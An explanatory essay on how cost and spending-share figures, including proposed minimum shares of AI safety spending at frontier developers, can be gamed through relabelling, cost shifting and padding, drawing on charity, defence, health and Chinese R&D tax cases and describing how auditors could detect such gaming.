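# Measuring AI safety spending: how cost figures are gamed, and how reports could be verified

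## What cost figures stand in for, and why AI safety spending is being measured

AI safety spending is the money, staff time or computing work that a company devotes to finding or reducing harm from its AI models, under a stated definition. Researchers and policy groups have asked AI companies to put a minimum share of their resources into this work, and some companies have made pledges or published figures. People outside a company can rarely tell whether the work has made its models safer, but they can more easily ask what the company spent on it.

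Budget-holders in other fields make the same substitution. A city that pays for job training knows within weeks what the course cost and how many people attended. To learn whether anyone found a job because of the course, the city would have to wait years and track a comparison group, so its budget office looks at the cost per trainee. That figure is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* similarly defines indicators as statistics that stand in for phenomena that are "not directly measurable".

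The relevant cost proxies are unit cost and spending share. A unit cost is the cost assigned to an activity divided by the number of units counted as its output, such as dollars per trainee. A spending share is the spending on one purpose divided by a stated total, such as the percentage of a research budget that goes to safety. Both let a funder compare organisations of different sizes, and both use figures from ledgers that organisations have to keep anyway.

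### When a measure becomes a target

A proxy is useful as long as it changes with the thing it stands for. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) accepts that metrics help measure systems and motivate behaviour, but warns that using them naively can distort a system until the metric undermines its purpose. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, two older observations, describe how this happens.

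Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so each bank targeted a measure of the money supply, usually the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart drew the lesson at a conference in Sydney, in *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement.

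In a later account of his own, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He also warned that authorities that have set a target often want to show success, so they may hold back from acting when they notice that the regulated party is manipulating the result.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, concerns public programmes. Campbell held that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was supposed to track. He counted these as two laws, and they describe different failures. In the first, the number becomes less accurate while the activity stays the same. For example, a police department under pressure to solve more crimes can raise its success rate by not recording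 some complaints. In the second, the activity itself gets worse. A Soviet nail factory with a production target in tonnes made its largest nails, and one with a target in number of items made its smallest.

Campbell also compared voting records with census records in Chicago. The vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. He thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs and money, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Similarly, a company's early, voluntary safety figures may have been accurate because nothing depended on them, so later figures may be less accurate if something does.

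Both laws are generalisations from cases, and Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. Neither law predicts how far a given figure will drift or which figures will remain reliable. Predicting this requires an explanation of why people respond to a target as they do.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who hires someone for a job with several parts and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. The worker does not mind effort up to a certain point and, without a bonus, will divide that effort however the employer asks. Spending more time on one task leaves less for the others.

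One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner wants the job finished on time, which anyone can check against a calendar, and done with care and attention to detail, which nobody can measure well enough to write into a contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contractor is willing to work 40 hours for a fixed fee, and that the value of the job is the hours of care multiplied by the hours spent on keeping to schedule. Under the fixed fee, the homeowner asks for 20 hours of each and gets a job worth 400. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, only hours spent on the schedule earn the contractor extra money, so every hour goes to the schedule. The contractor may even work 50 hours instead of 40, but the job is worth nothing because none of those hours go to care.

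A smaller bonus for speed does not help, because the contractor will keep working at both speed and care only if the homeowner pays equally for each. The homeowner cannot pay for care, since nobody can measure it. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract in this setting has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. They compared this to proposals to pay teachers by test scores, whose critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the skills on the test.

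The result depends on hours being interchangeable between the two tasks and on the job being worthless without the unmeasured part. In the more general version of the model, when work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive instead. Either case could apply to AI safety spending. Safety researchers need chips and salaries, so a company that has to raise its spending may well end up with more useful research. But if managers earn credit for the amount spent and none for what the research finds, they have a reason to prefer expensive projects to informative ones. The theory does not determine which effect is larger.

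Holmstrom and Milgrom also allowed for measures that workers can raise by doing things the employer never wanted, such as "the manipulation of accounting figures". If a worker can raise the measure in a way that wastes resources, the best bonus is weaker, which gives up some real effort to reduce waste. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) cited a later case at the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong but badly aimed bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

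### Low targets and high targets

Those who report cost figures have an incentive to understate them when the target is a low unit cost, and to overstate them when the target is a spending minimum. A spending minimum is a rule or pledge that a spending share be at least a given size.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 safety tests a year at a direct cost of $10 million. Another $2 million of shared costs, such as the wages of data-centre staff, could reasonably count towards the tests or towards something else. If a funder judges the company by its cost per test, it benefits from leaving out the shared costs and reporting $10,000 per test instead of $12,000. If a regulator requires the company to spend 20 percent of its $60 million research budget on safety, it benefits from including them. The share it reports then rises from 16.7 percent to the required 20 percent, with no change in the number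 or quality of the tests.

Companies can also game the denominator of each ratio. A company with a unit-cost target can lower its reported cost per test by counting more things as tests, and a company required to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety can raise its reported share by defining that budget more narrowly.

The direction also determines what an auditor should look for. When the target is a low cost, the auditor has to look for costs missing from the figure, and when it is a minimum, for costs that do not belong there. A procedure that is good at finding missing costs can miss wrongly included ones entirely. For example, checking that every invoice was entered in the safety account would not reveal whether any of them paid for something else. Proposals for AI safety spending mostly set minimums, so the main risk is overstatement.

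### Frontier developers and their compute

These proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of what they spend goes on compute, which means either the computing work used to train, test and run AI models or the chips that do it.

People mainly count compute in GPU-hours or FLOPs. A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip most developers use). A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. GPU-hours measure chip time rather than work done, so a chip reserved but left idle for an hour uses a GPU-hour without performing any FLOPs.

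A frontier developer needs compute to train new models, run research experiments, and serve customers, which means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Research compute is the compute a company uses to develop and study models, and it can be the larger share of the total. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that one frontier lab's 2026 accounts attribute at least 73 percent of compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers.

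Gan, an economist, treats safety research, capability research (work that makes models more powerful) and serving customers as competing uses of the same chips. Compute used for safety research neither earns revenue nor advances the company's next model, so a company might prefer to meet a safety commitment only on paper. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among its various uses. The same chips can train a commercial model one day and run a safety experiment the next, so a GPU-hour counts as safety spending only because someone recorded it that way, and outsiders can learn little from the chips themselves.

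### The call for one-third

The proposal that safety should receive a third of the budget came from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a consensus paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024. The paper called for large technology firms and government funding bodies to devote "at least one-third" of their AI research and development (R&D) spending to safety and ethical use. OpenAI had already pledged a share of its compute to safety research in 2023, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has since proposed minimum compute shares that the government would enforce.

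Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety. They argued that developers can improve capabilities by training bigger models with more computing power, but cannot solve the open safety problems that way. Some aspects of robustness (reliable behaviour in new situations) improve with size, while others stay the same or get worse. The internal workings of larger models are also harder to understand. They also reasoned that more research may make progress because few people have worked on many of these problems.

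This is a good argument for spending more, but a weaker one for spending a third. The publication estimate is a loose proxy, since it counts papers and reveals little about budgets or companies' unpublished work. The paper also gives no calculation that leads to one-third instead of a quarter or a half. It describes the amount as comparable to what companies and funders spend on AI capabilities, without explaining what the rest of the budget consists of. The purposes it lists are broad, ranging from testing models for dangerous abilities to reducing bias and building defences against misuse, so two companies could both claim to meet the one-third standard and mean different things by it.

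Spending is only an input to safety. A company could devote a third of its budget to safety and end up no safer, because the research failed or was never likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues concede part of this point, writing that they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. They argue that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. That justifies paying for research that may fail, but it does not make the amount paid a measure of safety.

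A better defence of measuring inputs is that an outsider can observe them before any harm occurs. A city can wait to see whether its trainees find jobs and change the programme if they do not. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, points out that judging by results does not work where a single failure would be irreversible. It therefore argues for forward-looking assessments of risk, which it regards as a better proxy than any compute share. It admits, though, that such assessments are subjective and that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. It describes compute shares as imperfect proxies for lower risk, but "quantitative and verifiable".

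The defence works better for low figures than for high ones. If a company spends almost nothing on safety, it is probably not doing much safety research, and a regulator can learn this years before an accident. A high figure shows only that resources went to something the company calls safety, and a company under a spending minimum has a strong incentive to report one.

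## How a unit cost is made to look lower

As a formula, the unit cost from the previous section is:

unit cost = assigned cost ÷ counted units

An organisation lowers its unit cost honestly when it does the same work with fewer people, machines or hours. It can also lower the figure without such savings, by assigning less cost to the activity or counting more units. Some of these methods change only the accounts, while others change the work itself and may cost the organisation extra money.

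Most of the evidence comes from charities, manufacturers, hospitals and weapons programmes. The one well-known AI case is the reported training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

### Moving costs to another budget

The simplest method is to charge a cost to something else. As in the earlier safety-test example, a manager can move overhead (shared costs such as rent) to another department's budget. Managers can also move direct costs, as happens at some US charities.

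A charity's fundraising cost is a unit cost, the number of cents it spends to raise a dollar. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game*, the Better Business Bureau's advisory service told donors to give only to charities that spent at most 35 cents on fundraising for every dollar they collected. Charities that raise money by telephone find such a limit hard to meet. *Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) cites New York State figures showing that professional fundraisers kept 73 cents of every dollar they raised by telemarketing between 1994 and 2001.

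In their worked example, a charity raises $100,000 by itself and spends $20,000 doing so. It then hires a telemarketing firm, which collects $25,000, keeps $18,750 as its fee and passes on $6,250. Under US tax rules, the charity should report the full $25,000 as income and the fee as a fundraising expense, which gives a cost of 31 cents per dollar raised. If it reports only the $6,250 it received and leaves out the fee, the cost falls to 19 cents. If it reports the income correctly but reports half of the fee as spending on its charitable programmes, the cost is 24 cents.

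Several states require telemarketing firms to file their own reports, which Keating and colleagues compared with 4,063 annual tax returns from 1,382 charities. In 27 percent of the returns, the charity reported either total contributions smaller than the amount telemarketers had collected for it or no fundraising expense at all, so it had apparently reported only its net proceeds. Of the remaining returns, 12 percent showed a total fundraising expense below the telemarketers' fees alone. These tests miss any charity with enough other income or expense to hide the gap. In the published version of the study, Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2008) found that 74 percent of filings failed to report telemarketing expenses properly. This figure may be higher because they also checked whether charities had classified the cost as professional fundraising fees.

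Keating and colleagues concluded that many of the charities that reported only net proceeds lacked accounting skill rather than honesty. Small and unaudited charities were more likely to report this way, while charities with especially expensive campaigns were no more likely to do so than others. The effect on a donor comparing two charities is the same either way, so an auditor should not wait for evidence of a motive.

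The clearest sign that an organisation has moved costs elsewhere is a reported cost of zero for an activity it plainly does. The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* describes a study in which 37 percent of US nonprofits with at least $50,000 in private contributions reported no fundraising or special event costs for 2000, as did more than 18 percent of those raising $5 million or more. A later count, covered by Nonprofit Quarterly, put the share at 41 percent among nonprofits with annual budgets of $1 million or more. If the reported figure is low but not zero, an auditor can compare it with the recipient's own records of the money.

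### Capitalising costs and changing their dates

Capitalising a cost means recording it as an asset and charging it to the accounts over the years the organisation uses it. Suppose a company spends $6 million on a testing platform that will last three years, and runs 1,000 tests a year. Charging the whole amount at once adds $6,000 to the cost of each test in the first year and nothing afterwards, while capitalising it adds $2,000 to the cost of each test in all three years.

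Capitalising a purchase means recording it as an asset and spreading its cost over the years the company uses it. This is often correct for equipment that lasts, but it is misleading when a company capitalises something it will use up within the year, such as routine maintenance, or leaves the yearly charge out of the unit cost. An auditor can spot this by comparing the cash the company paid out with the cost it reported. If the cash paid is much larger and recorded assets have grown by about the difference, the company has probably recorded the missing cost as an asset.

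A manager can also postpone the spending itself. HKUST (2013), a university in Hong Kong, cites a survey in which 80 percent of chief financial officers had cut research, advertising or maintenance to deliver the earnings they wanted. Putting off a repair from December to January lowers this year's unit cost and raises next year's, and the repair may be more expensive by then. Spending that dips just before the reporting date and recovers just after it is the sign of such a delay. Averaging the unit cost over several years removes most of the benefit.

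Stricter accounting rules may push managers from changing accounting estimates towards changing real operations. *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) reports that financial executives in two surveys were more willing to do the latter. One likely reason is that auditors and regulators rarely question decisions about prices and production. According to HKUST, Amy Zang found that managers switch between the two practices depending on the drawbacks of each.

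### Choosing the definition and resetting the baseline

An organisation with several legitimate unit costs can quote the lowest. US law recognises two for major weapons programmes. The procurement unit cost divides the money for buying the weapons by the number bought. The acquisition unit cost also includes development and any construction the programme needs. Suppose the government spends $10 billion developing an aircraft and $20 billion buying 100 of them. The procurement unit cost is $200 million and the acquisition unit cost is $300 million. People also quote a "flyaway" cost, which is lower still because it leaves out spare parts and support equipment.

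Whether a unit cost should include development money depends on the decision being made. An official deciding whether to buy ten more aircraft should ignore that money, because the government has already spent it, but an official deciding whether to begin a programme should include it. The figure for ten more aircraft is misleading when someone uses it to defend the whole programme, because it leaves out the cost of development.

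Cost growth also depends on the baseline, the earlier estimate against which officials measure it. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, the Department of Defense must notify Congress when a programme's unit cost rises at least 15 percent above its current baseline. Suppose a $100 million aircraft becomes 14 percent more expensive three times, and officials set a new baseline after each increase. The aircraft now costs $148 million, but it has never reached the 15 percent threshold. Congress addressed this in 2006 by adding a second threshold of 30 percent above the original baseline, which this aircraft would have crossed. However, the department can replace even the original baseline after a severe enough overrun, if it certifies that the programme should continue.

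Readers should be suspicious of a unit cost given without a list of what it includes, and of a percentage increase given without a baseline date. If the definition or the baseline changed during the period, the organisation should be able to give the figure under both the old and the new one.

### Leaving out early and failed work

A finished product usually depends on experiments, prototypes and failed attempts. An organisation that counts only the final, successful attempt can report a cost that is accurate for that attempt but far below the cost of repeating the whole project.

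The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a unit cost of $5.576 million for one finished model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). To get this figure, DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours of three training stages by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, the type of chip it used.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning from 14.8 trillion pieces of text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
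| Context extension (learning to handle longer inputs) | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (learning to follow instructions and reason) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek disclosed that this number covered only the "official training" and left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component of a system to see how much it contributed.) The calculation also omits salaries, and it uses a rental price for the 2,048 chips, although the company describes them as its own cluster.

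The GPU-hours look plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the size of the model and the amount of training text. But it puts the cost at only $2.9 million, at an implied price of roughly $1.16 per GPU-hour. Two calculations that nearly agree on GPU-hours can therefore differ almost twofold in dollars.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses the reported $6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 as an example of how narrow accounting makes a capable model look cheap. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model from the company's R1 series, a method called distillation. Casper and colleagues object that the reported cost excludes training the teacher, and conclude that the actual costs were "much greater".

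DeepSeek's report describes distilling reasoning ability from an R1 model during post-training and says this "notably improves" the new model's reasoning, yet post-training accounts for only $10,000 of the total. The calculation leaves out the cost of training the R1 model, and DeepSeek doesn't list it among the exclusions, so a reader who checked only that list would not learn that the new model might depend on another expensive one.

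Casper and colleagues' criticism goes too far in describing the $6 million as the model's total "direct development costs". DeepSeek called it a training cost and stated that it excluded earlier research. Casper and colleagues also had no figure for the teacher model's cost, because DeepSeek had not published one when they wrote. The $6 million does leave out real costs, but these two documents don't show how much. Much of the misunderstanding came from readers who repeated the number without the exclusion stated in the next sentence.

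*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the open model of the same name, reports how much time passed during training instead of a single dollar figure, and describes some of the work that a count of pre-training hours would miss. For one stage, the developers tried four learning rates (settings for how strongly a model adjusts to each example), running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of 36,864 GPU-hours. Counting only the run they kept would have given 9,216 GPU-hours, a quarter of the total, although nobody could have known beforehand which run to keep.

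Some tables also list together figures that leave out different costs. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million and another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, at $0.53 million. The smaller figure covers only one late stage of training. The table labels it that way, but an official who skimmed the cost column might conclude that MiniMax-M1 cost about a tenth as much to make as DeepSeek-V3.

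The best sign that a cost figure leaves out work is a gap between the computing time the equipment could supply and the time the report accounts for. A cluster of 2,048 chips can supply about 18 million GPU-hours a year. DeepSeek's figure covers 2.8 million, or just under two months of continuous use. This gap isn't improper, but estimating the full cost of developing the model requires knowing how the chips were used the rest of the time.

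### Making units that nobody needs

A factory can lower its unit cost by producing more than it can sell. Suppose it has fixed costs of $1 million a year, however much it produces, and spends another $50 per unit on materials and labour. Making 10,000 units costs $1.5 million, or $150 each, while making 20,000 costs $2 million, or $100 each.

A factory that makes 10,000 units for $1.5 million has a unit cost of $150. If it spends another $500,000 to make 20,000 units, its unit cost falls by a third, to $100. If customers want all 20,000, the factory has become more efficient. If they want only 10,000, it has spent the extra $500,000 on goods nobody needs, and its cost per useful unit has risen to $200.

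Ordinary accounting can make this look even better. A manufacturer spreads its fixed costs over every unit it makes, and counts the cost of a unit as an expense only when it sells that unit. By making 20,000 units and selling 10,000, the manufacturer reduces its reported expense for the year from $1.5 million to $1 million. It records the other $1 million as the value of its unsold goods. Its reported profit rises by $500,000, even though it spent $500,000 more in cash.

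Roychowdhury looked for this behaviour in 21,758 annual results from 4,252 firms between 1987 and 2001, focusing on 503 results in which the firm had made a profit of less than 0.5 percent of its assets. A firm about to report a small loss has a strong reason to turn it into a small profit. Roychowdhury then estimated what each firm's production should have cost, given its sales and the costs of other firms in the same industry and year. In the 503 suspect results, production costs were higher than expected by about 5 percent of assets. Inventories had grown unusually fast, and cash flow was lower by 2 percent of assets, a substantial gap given that the typical firm's cash flow was about 8 percent.

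Overproduction does not explain all of this, because firms can also avoid a loss by offering discounts, which also raise production costs relative to sales. But the excess was larger among manufacturers, which suggests that some of it came from stockpiling, since service firms cannot store what they sell. Srivastava, an accounting researcher, raised a more serious objection by showing that models of this type cannot distinguish manipulation from a firm's competitive strategy. For example, a firm may build up stock because it expects to sell it. Roychowdhury's results are therefore good evidence of a pattern, but they do not prove that any particular firm manipulated its figures.

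One remedy is to report the cost of unused capacity separately from the cost of the goods. Bruggen, Krishnan and Sedatole (2011) describe an argument among management accountants that this would weaken the temptation to overproduce, provided that the people who control the capacity are also responsible for its cost. If the factory above can make 20,000 units a year, it would charge $50 of fixed cost to each unit, so every unit would cost $100 no matter how many it made. At 10,000 units, it would report the remaining $500,000 of fixed cost as the cost of unused capacity. Making surplus goods would no longer reduce the unit cost.

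Safety testing has the same cost structure as the factory. Building a test environment and hiring people to run it is expensive, but running one more test is cheap. Suppose a company has $1 million in fixed costs and spends $50 to run each test. If it runs 10,000 different tests, the average cost is $150. If it then changes a few words in every test and runs those versions too, the average falls to $100, though the company may have learned very little more. If software can produce and run each variant for $1 instead of $50, the variants add only $10,000 to the total and the average falls to $75.50. The company also doesn't need a warehouse for the extra tests, as a factory would for surplus goods.

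Some repetition is useful, because AI models can respond differently to small changes in wording, and a tester may need many variants to find out how often a failure occurs. The extra tests are justified if someone needed their results before the unit cost became a target. Overproduction in a factory shows up as growing stock and weak cash flow. The signs of it in testing are a rising total cost, a falling unit cost, and new tests that mostly pass or fail exactly as the originals did.

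### Counting easier units or splitting them

A manager can make a unit cost look lower by producing more of whatever is cheapest to produce. In the early 1990s, the government judged English health authorities, which bought care for local patients, by a "purchaser efficiency index". This was the amount of approved activity they bought for each pound, the inverse of a unit cost. In *Take aim at NHS targets*, John Appleby of the King's Fund, a health research charity, recalls "straight lying" as well as some authorities concentrating on whichever operations would most improve the ratio.

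Suppose an AI company runs 100 tests in which outside experts try to misuse its model, at $20,000 each, and 900 automated tests at $200 each. Its average cost per test is $2,180. The next year, at the same prices, it runs 50 expert tests and 1,950 automated ones, and its average falls to $695. The average fell only because the company ran half as many expert tests and more than twice as many automated ones.

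An auditor can expose this by applying the new prices to the old mix. In the example, 100 expert tests and 900 automated ones would still cost $2,180 on average, so the whole improvement came from the change in mix. The auditor can do this only if the company reports each type of test separately, instead of giving a single average.

Splitting a unit is even easier. If an expert test costs $20,000 and consists of ten conversations with the model, the company can start counting each conversation as a test, which lowers the reported cost per test to $2,000. The number of tests then jumps on the date the definition changes, while staff hours, computing time and total cost stay the same.

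Managers under pressure can also stretch the rules for classifying units. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines English public health care in the early 2000s, when the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance organisations and managers risked losing their jobs over poor results. The targets mostly concerned waiting and response times rather than costs, but managers faced similar choices about what to count. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The share of emergency calls they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent in some areas to over 50 percent in others, a much wider range than differences in patients' health could easily explain.

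Official inspectors also found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes and too few responses just after it, whereas unaltered records would show the number of responses falling gradually from one minute to the next. Similar bunching is worth looking for wherever a unit counts only if it meets a threshold.

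### Lowering quality

The last way to lower a unit cost is to reduce the quality of the unit. Unit cost doesn't measure quality, so a careless test counts the same as a careful one. In *Getting What We Pay For*, a detailed study of nine US nonprofits, Wing and Hager found that smaller organisations tended to spend less on administration, partly because they relied on grants that limited overhead, and that the low spending made them less effective.

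Bevan and Hood describe a major hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and probably more. Other hospitals had a four-hour limit for seeing emergency patients, which began only when patients entered the department, so they kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting it.

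The targets may still have done some good. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. Official figures show that by March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting over a year for planned hospital admission. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Bevan and Hood accept that the reported improvements were dramatic, but conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real or how much unmeasured care suffered. No one had systematically audited the data. The studies they cite found gaming in 7 to 33 percent of the organisations examined, which is a serious problem but not enough to dismiss the whole improvement.

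A survey of patients provided one of the few independent checks. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had. Such a gap is the main sign of falling quality, and finding it requires a source other than the organisation's own records. An outside expert could check safety tests by repeating a sample of them, or by giving the company a model with a known fault and seeing whether its cheaper tests still detect it.

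## How a spending share is made to look higher

A company that must spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety benefits from reporting a higher share, even if it does no more safety work. Suppose a company spends $10 million of its $100 million research budget on safety, and a regulator requires 15 percent. The company could comply by moving $5 million from other research to new safety research. It could also use any of the following methods to report 15 percent without learning anything more about the safety of its models.

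| Method | What the company does | Safety spending | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Records $5 million of existing data-cleaning work as safety work | $15 million | $100 million |
| Padding | Spends an extra $5.9 million repeating tests whose results it already has | $15.9 million | $105.9 million |
| Inflated prices to a related party | Pays a sister company $5.9 million above the market price for the same tests | $15.9 million | $105.9 million |
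| Shifting dates | Pays in December for $5.9 million of tests it would normally buy in January | $15.9 million | $105.9 million |
| Shrinking the total | Renames $33.3 million of research "product development" and leaves it out | $10 million | $66.7 million |

Relabelling means moving existing spending into a favoured category without changing what anyone does. It costs almost nothing, because the company only edits its accounts. Padding is real extra spending made only to raise the reported figure. The company in the example needs $5.9 million of padding to raise its share as much as $5 million of relabelling would, because padding also increases total spending.

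A related party is a person or company with close ties to the one reporting, such as a firm with the same owner. Overpaying a sister company looks just like padding in the company's own accounts, but the owner of both companies loses nothing. Moving next year's safety spending into this year lowers next year's figure, so the company has to do it again each December or report a lower share. Shrinking the reported total raises the share without changing the safety account, so an auditor who checks only that account will miss it.

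The best evidence on how often organisations do these things comes from research tax breaks and health insurance, because governments in those fields collect detailed accounts from thousands of companies.

### Chinese firms at a tax threshold

China's InnoCom programme gives a lower corporate income tax rate to firms whose R&D spending is a large enough share of their revenue. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to estimate how much of firms' reported R&D was real.

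From 2008 to 2011, a Chinese tax programme let firms pay 15 percent tax on their profits instead of 25 percent if they reported enough R&D spending and met its other requirements. The required share of sales was 6 percent for firms with annual sales below 50 million yuan, 4 percent for those with sales between 50 and 200 million, and 3 percent for larger firms. A firm with sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million therefore had to report 9 million in R&D. If it reported 8.9 million, it paid 7.5 million in tax. Reporting another 100,000 yuan would have cut its tax by 3 million, to 4.5 million, provided it met the other requirements.

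The records covered about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. In 2011, firms' reported R&D shares bunched at or just above 3, 4 and 6 percent, much as English ambulance response times had bunched at eight minutes. Each spike appeared only among firms of the size that threshold applied to. Large foreign-owned firms provided a further check, because they had their own tax breaks before 2008 and bunched at 3 percent only after the government removed those breaks.

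Chen and colleagues measured the response by counting how many firms reported each R&D share and fitting a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the region around the threshold. They used the curve to estimate how many firms would have reported each share in that region without the tax cut. Comparing this with the actual counts, they estimated that the programme raised reported R&D in the region in 2011 by about 25 percent for large firms, 17 percent for medium firms and 10 percent for small ones.

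Bunching shows that firms responded to the tax cut, but not whether they did more research or relabelled other spending. A firm that hires ten engineers and a firm that relabels ten managers' salaries as R&D can end up at the same point on the graph. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese firms record R&D under administrative expenses, alongside managers' salaries, business travel and office equipment. If a firm does more research, its other administrative expenses should stay about the same, but if it relabels them as R&D, they should fall as R&D rises.

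They did fall abruptly at the threshold for each size of firm. Among large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D needed to qualify. The researchers found no drop when they tested each group of firms at another group's threshold.

The drop alone does not measure relabelling, because firms choose whether to join the programme, and those that join may differ from the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm decides how much research to do and how much to relabel. Research costs money but makes the firm more productive later, and some firms have better opportunities for it than others. Relabelling avoids that expense but carries a risk of punishment, which grows with the proportion relabelled. They adjusted the model until 30,000 simulated firms resembled the real large firms in bunching, administrative expenses and productivity.

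In the best-fitting model, an average of 24.2 percent of the R&D that firms reported was other spending relabelled as R&D. At that rate, a firm that reported spending 3 percent of its sales on R&D would have spent about 2.3 percent. The relabelled share was 4.3 percent for the firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3 percent for the firm at the ninetieth, and firms with few worthwhile research projects tended to relabel more. The median firm that responded to the programme also increased its real R&D by 16.4 percent.

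The weak point is the interpretation of the fall in administrative expenses. Some firms may have cut office costs to pay for research, and others may have started to record research that they used to count as general administration. When Chen and colleagues assumed that such changes caused a quarter of the fall, their other main results barely changed. Even so, 24.2 percent is a model's estimate, not a count of false entries that auditors found.

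An outsider could make a similar comparison at an AI company. If the company reports 50,000 more GPU-hours of safety research in one quarter and 50,000 fewer of general research, it has either moved chips to safety research or relabeled general research as safety research. The totals would be the same in both cases, so the outsider would need records of the jobs that ran on the chips.

A firm can also reach 3 percent by reporting lower sales, but the Chinese firms' reported sales did not dip at the thresholds. The firms also did not exaggerate their sales to enter a size group with a lower threshold. Chen and colleagues point out that the tax authority keeps invoices from each firm's trading partners, which makes it hard to hide a sale or invent a purchase. Managers also dislike reporting low sales because their superiors judge them on sales. The firms manipulated costs instead, moving them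 from one internal category to another where no outsider held a matching record.

### US health insurers and the 80 percent rule

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, has required private health insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims and improving the quality of care, or 85 percent for plans sold to large employers. This share is called the medical loss ratio. An insurer that falls short has to refund the difference, so one that collects $100 in premiums and spends $79 owes its customers $1. Insurers paid over $1 billion in rebates for 2011.

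Medical claims are fairly easy to define because a doctor or hospital bills for each one, but "quality improvement" is much less clear. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that administers the rule, found that some insurers counted only direct costs, such as the salaries of staff who did the work. Others added a portion of their overhead, marketing, office space and computer systems, according to CMS's text in ACA Signups' *NBPP 2023 Part 6*.

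An allocation rule is the stated method for dividing a shared cost among purposes, and these insurers were using a generous one. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million, pays $77 million in claims and spends $2 million on nurses who help patients manage diabetes. Its ratio is 79 percent, and it owes $1 million in rebates. If it assigns $1 million of head-office rent and marketing to the nurses' programme, its ratio becomes 80 percent and it owes nothing, although patients' care hasn't changed.

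CMS ended this practice with a rule that it summarised in *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022). Insurers may now count only expenses directly related to improving quality. CMS later applied the same ban to private plans in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The accounting firm Myers and Stauffer notes in *Prohibited Costs in QIA* that the earlier lack of clarity had produced "wide discrepancies" in what insurers reported and "an unequal playing field". An insurer that left its rent out of the ratio could owe rebates that a less scrupulous competitor avoided.

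CMS also used the 2022 rule to change how insurers account for incentive payments to doctors and hospitals. Insurers can easily use these payments to overpay a related party. For example, an insurer that expects to owe $1 million in rebates could instead pay a $1 million bonus to a hospital group with the same owner. If the bonus counts as medical spending, the insurer's ratio rises and the owner keeps the money.

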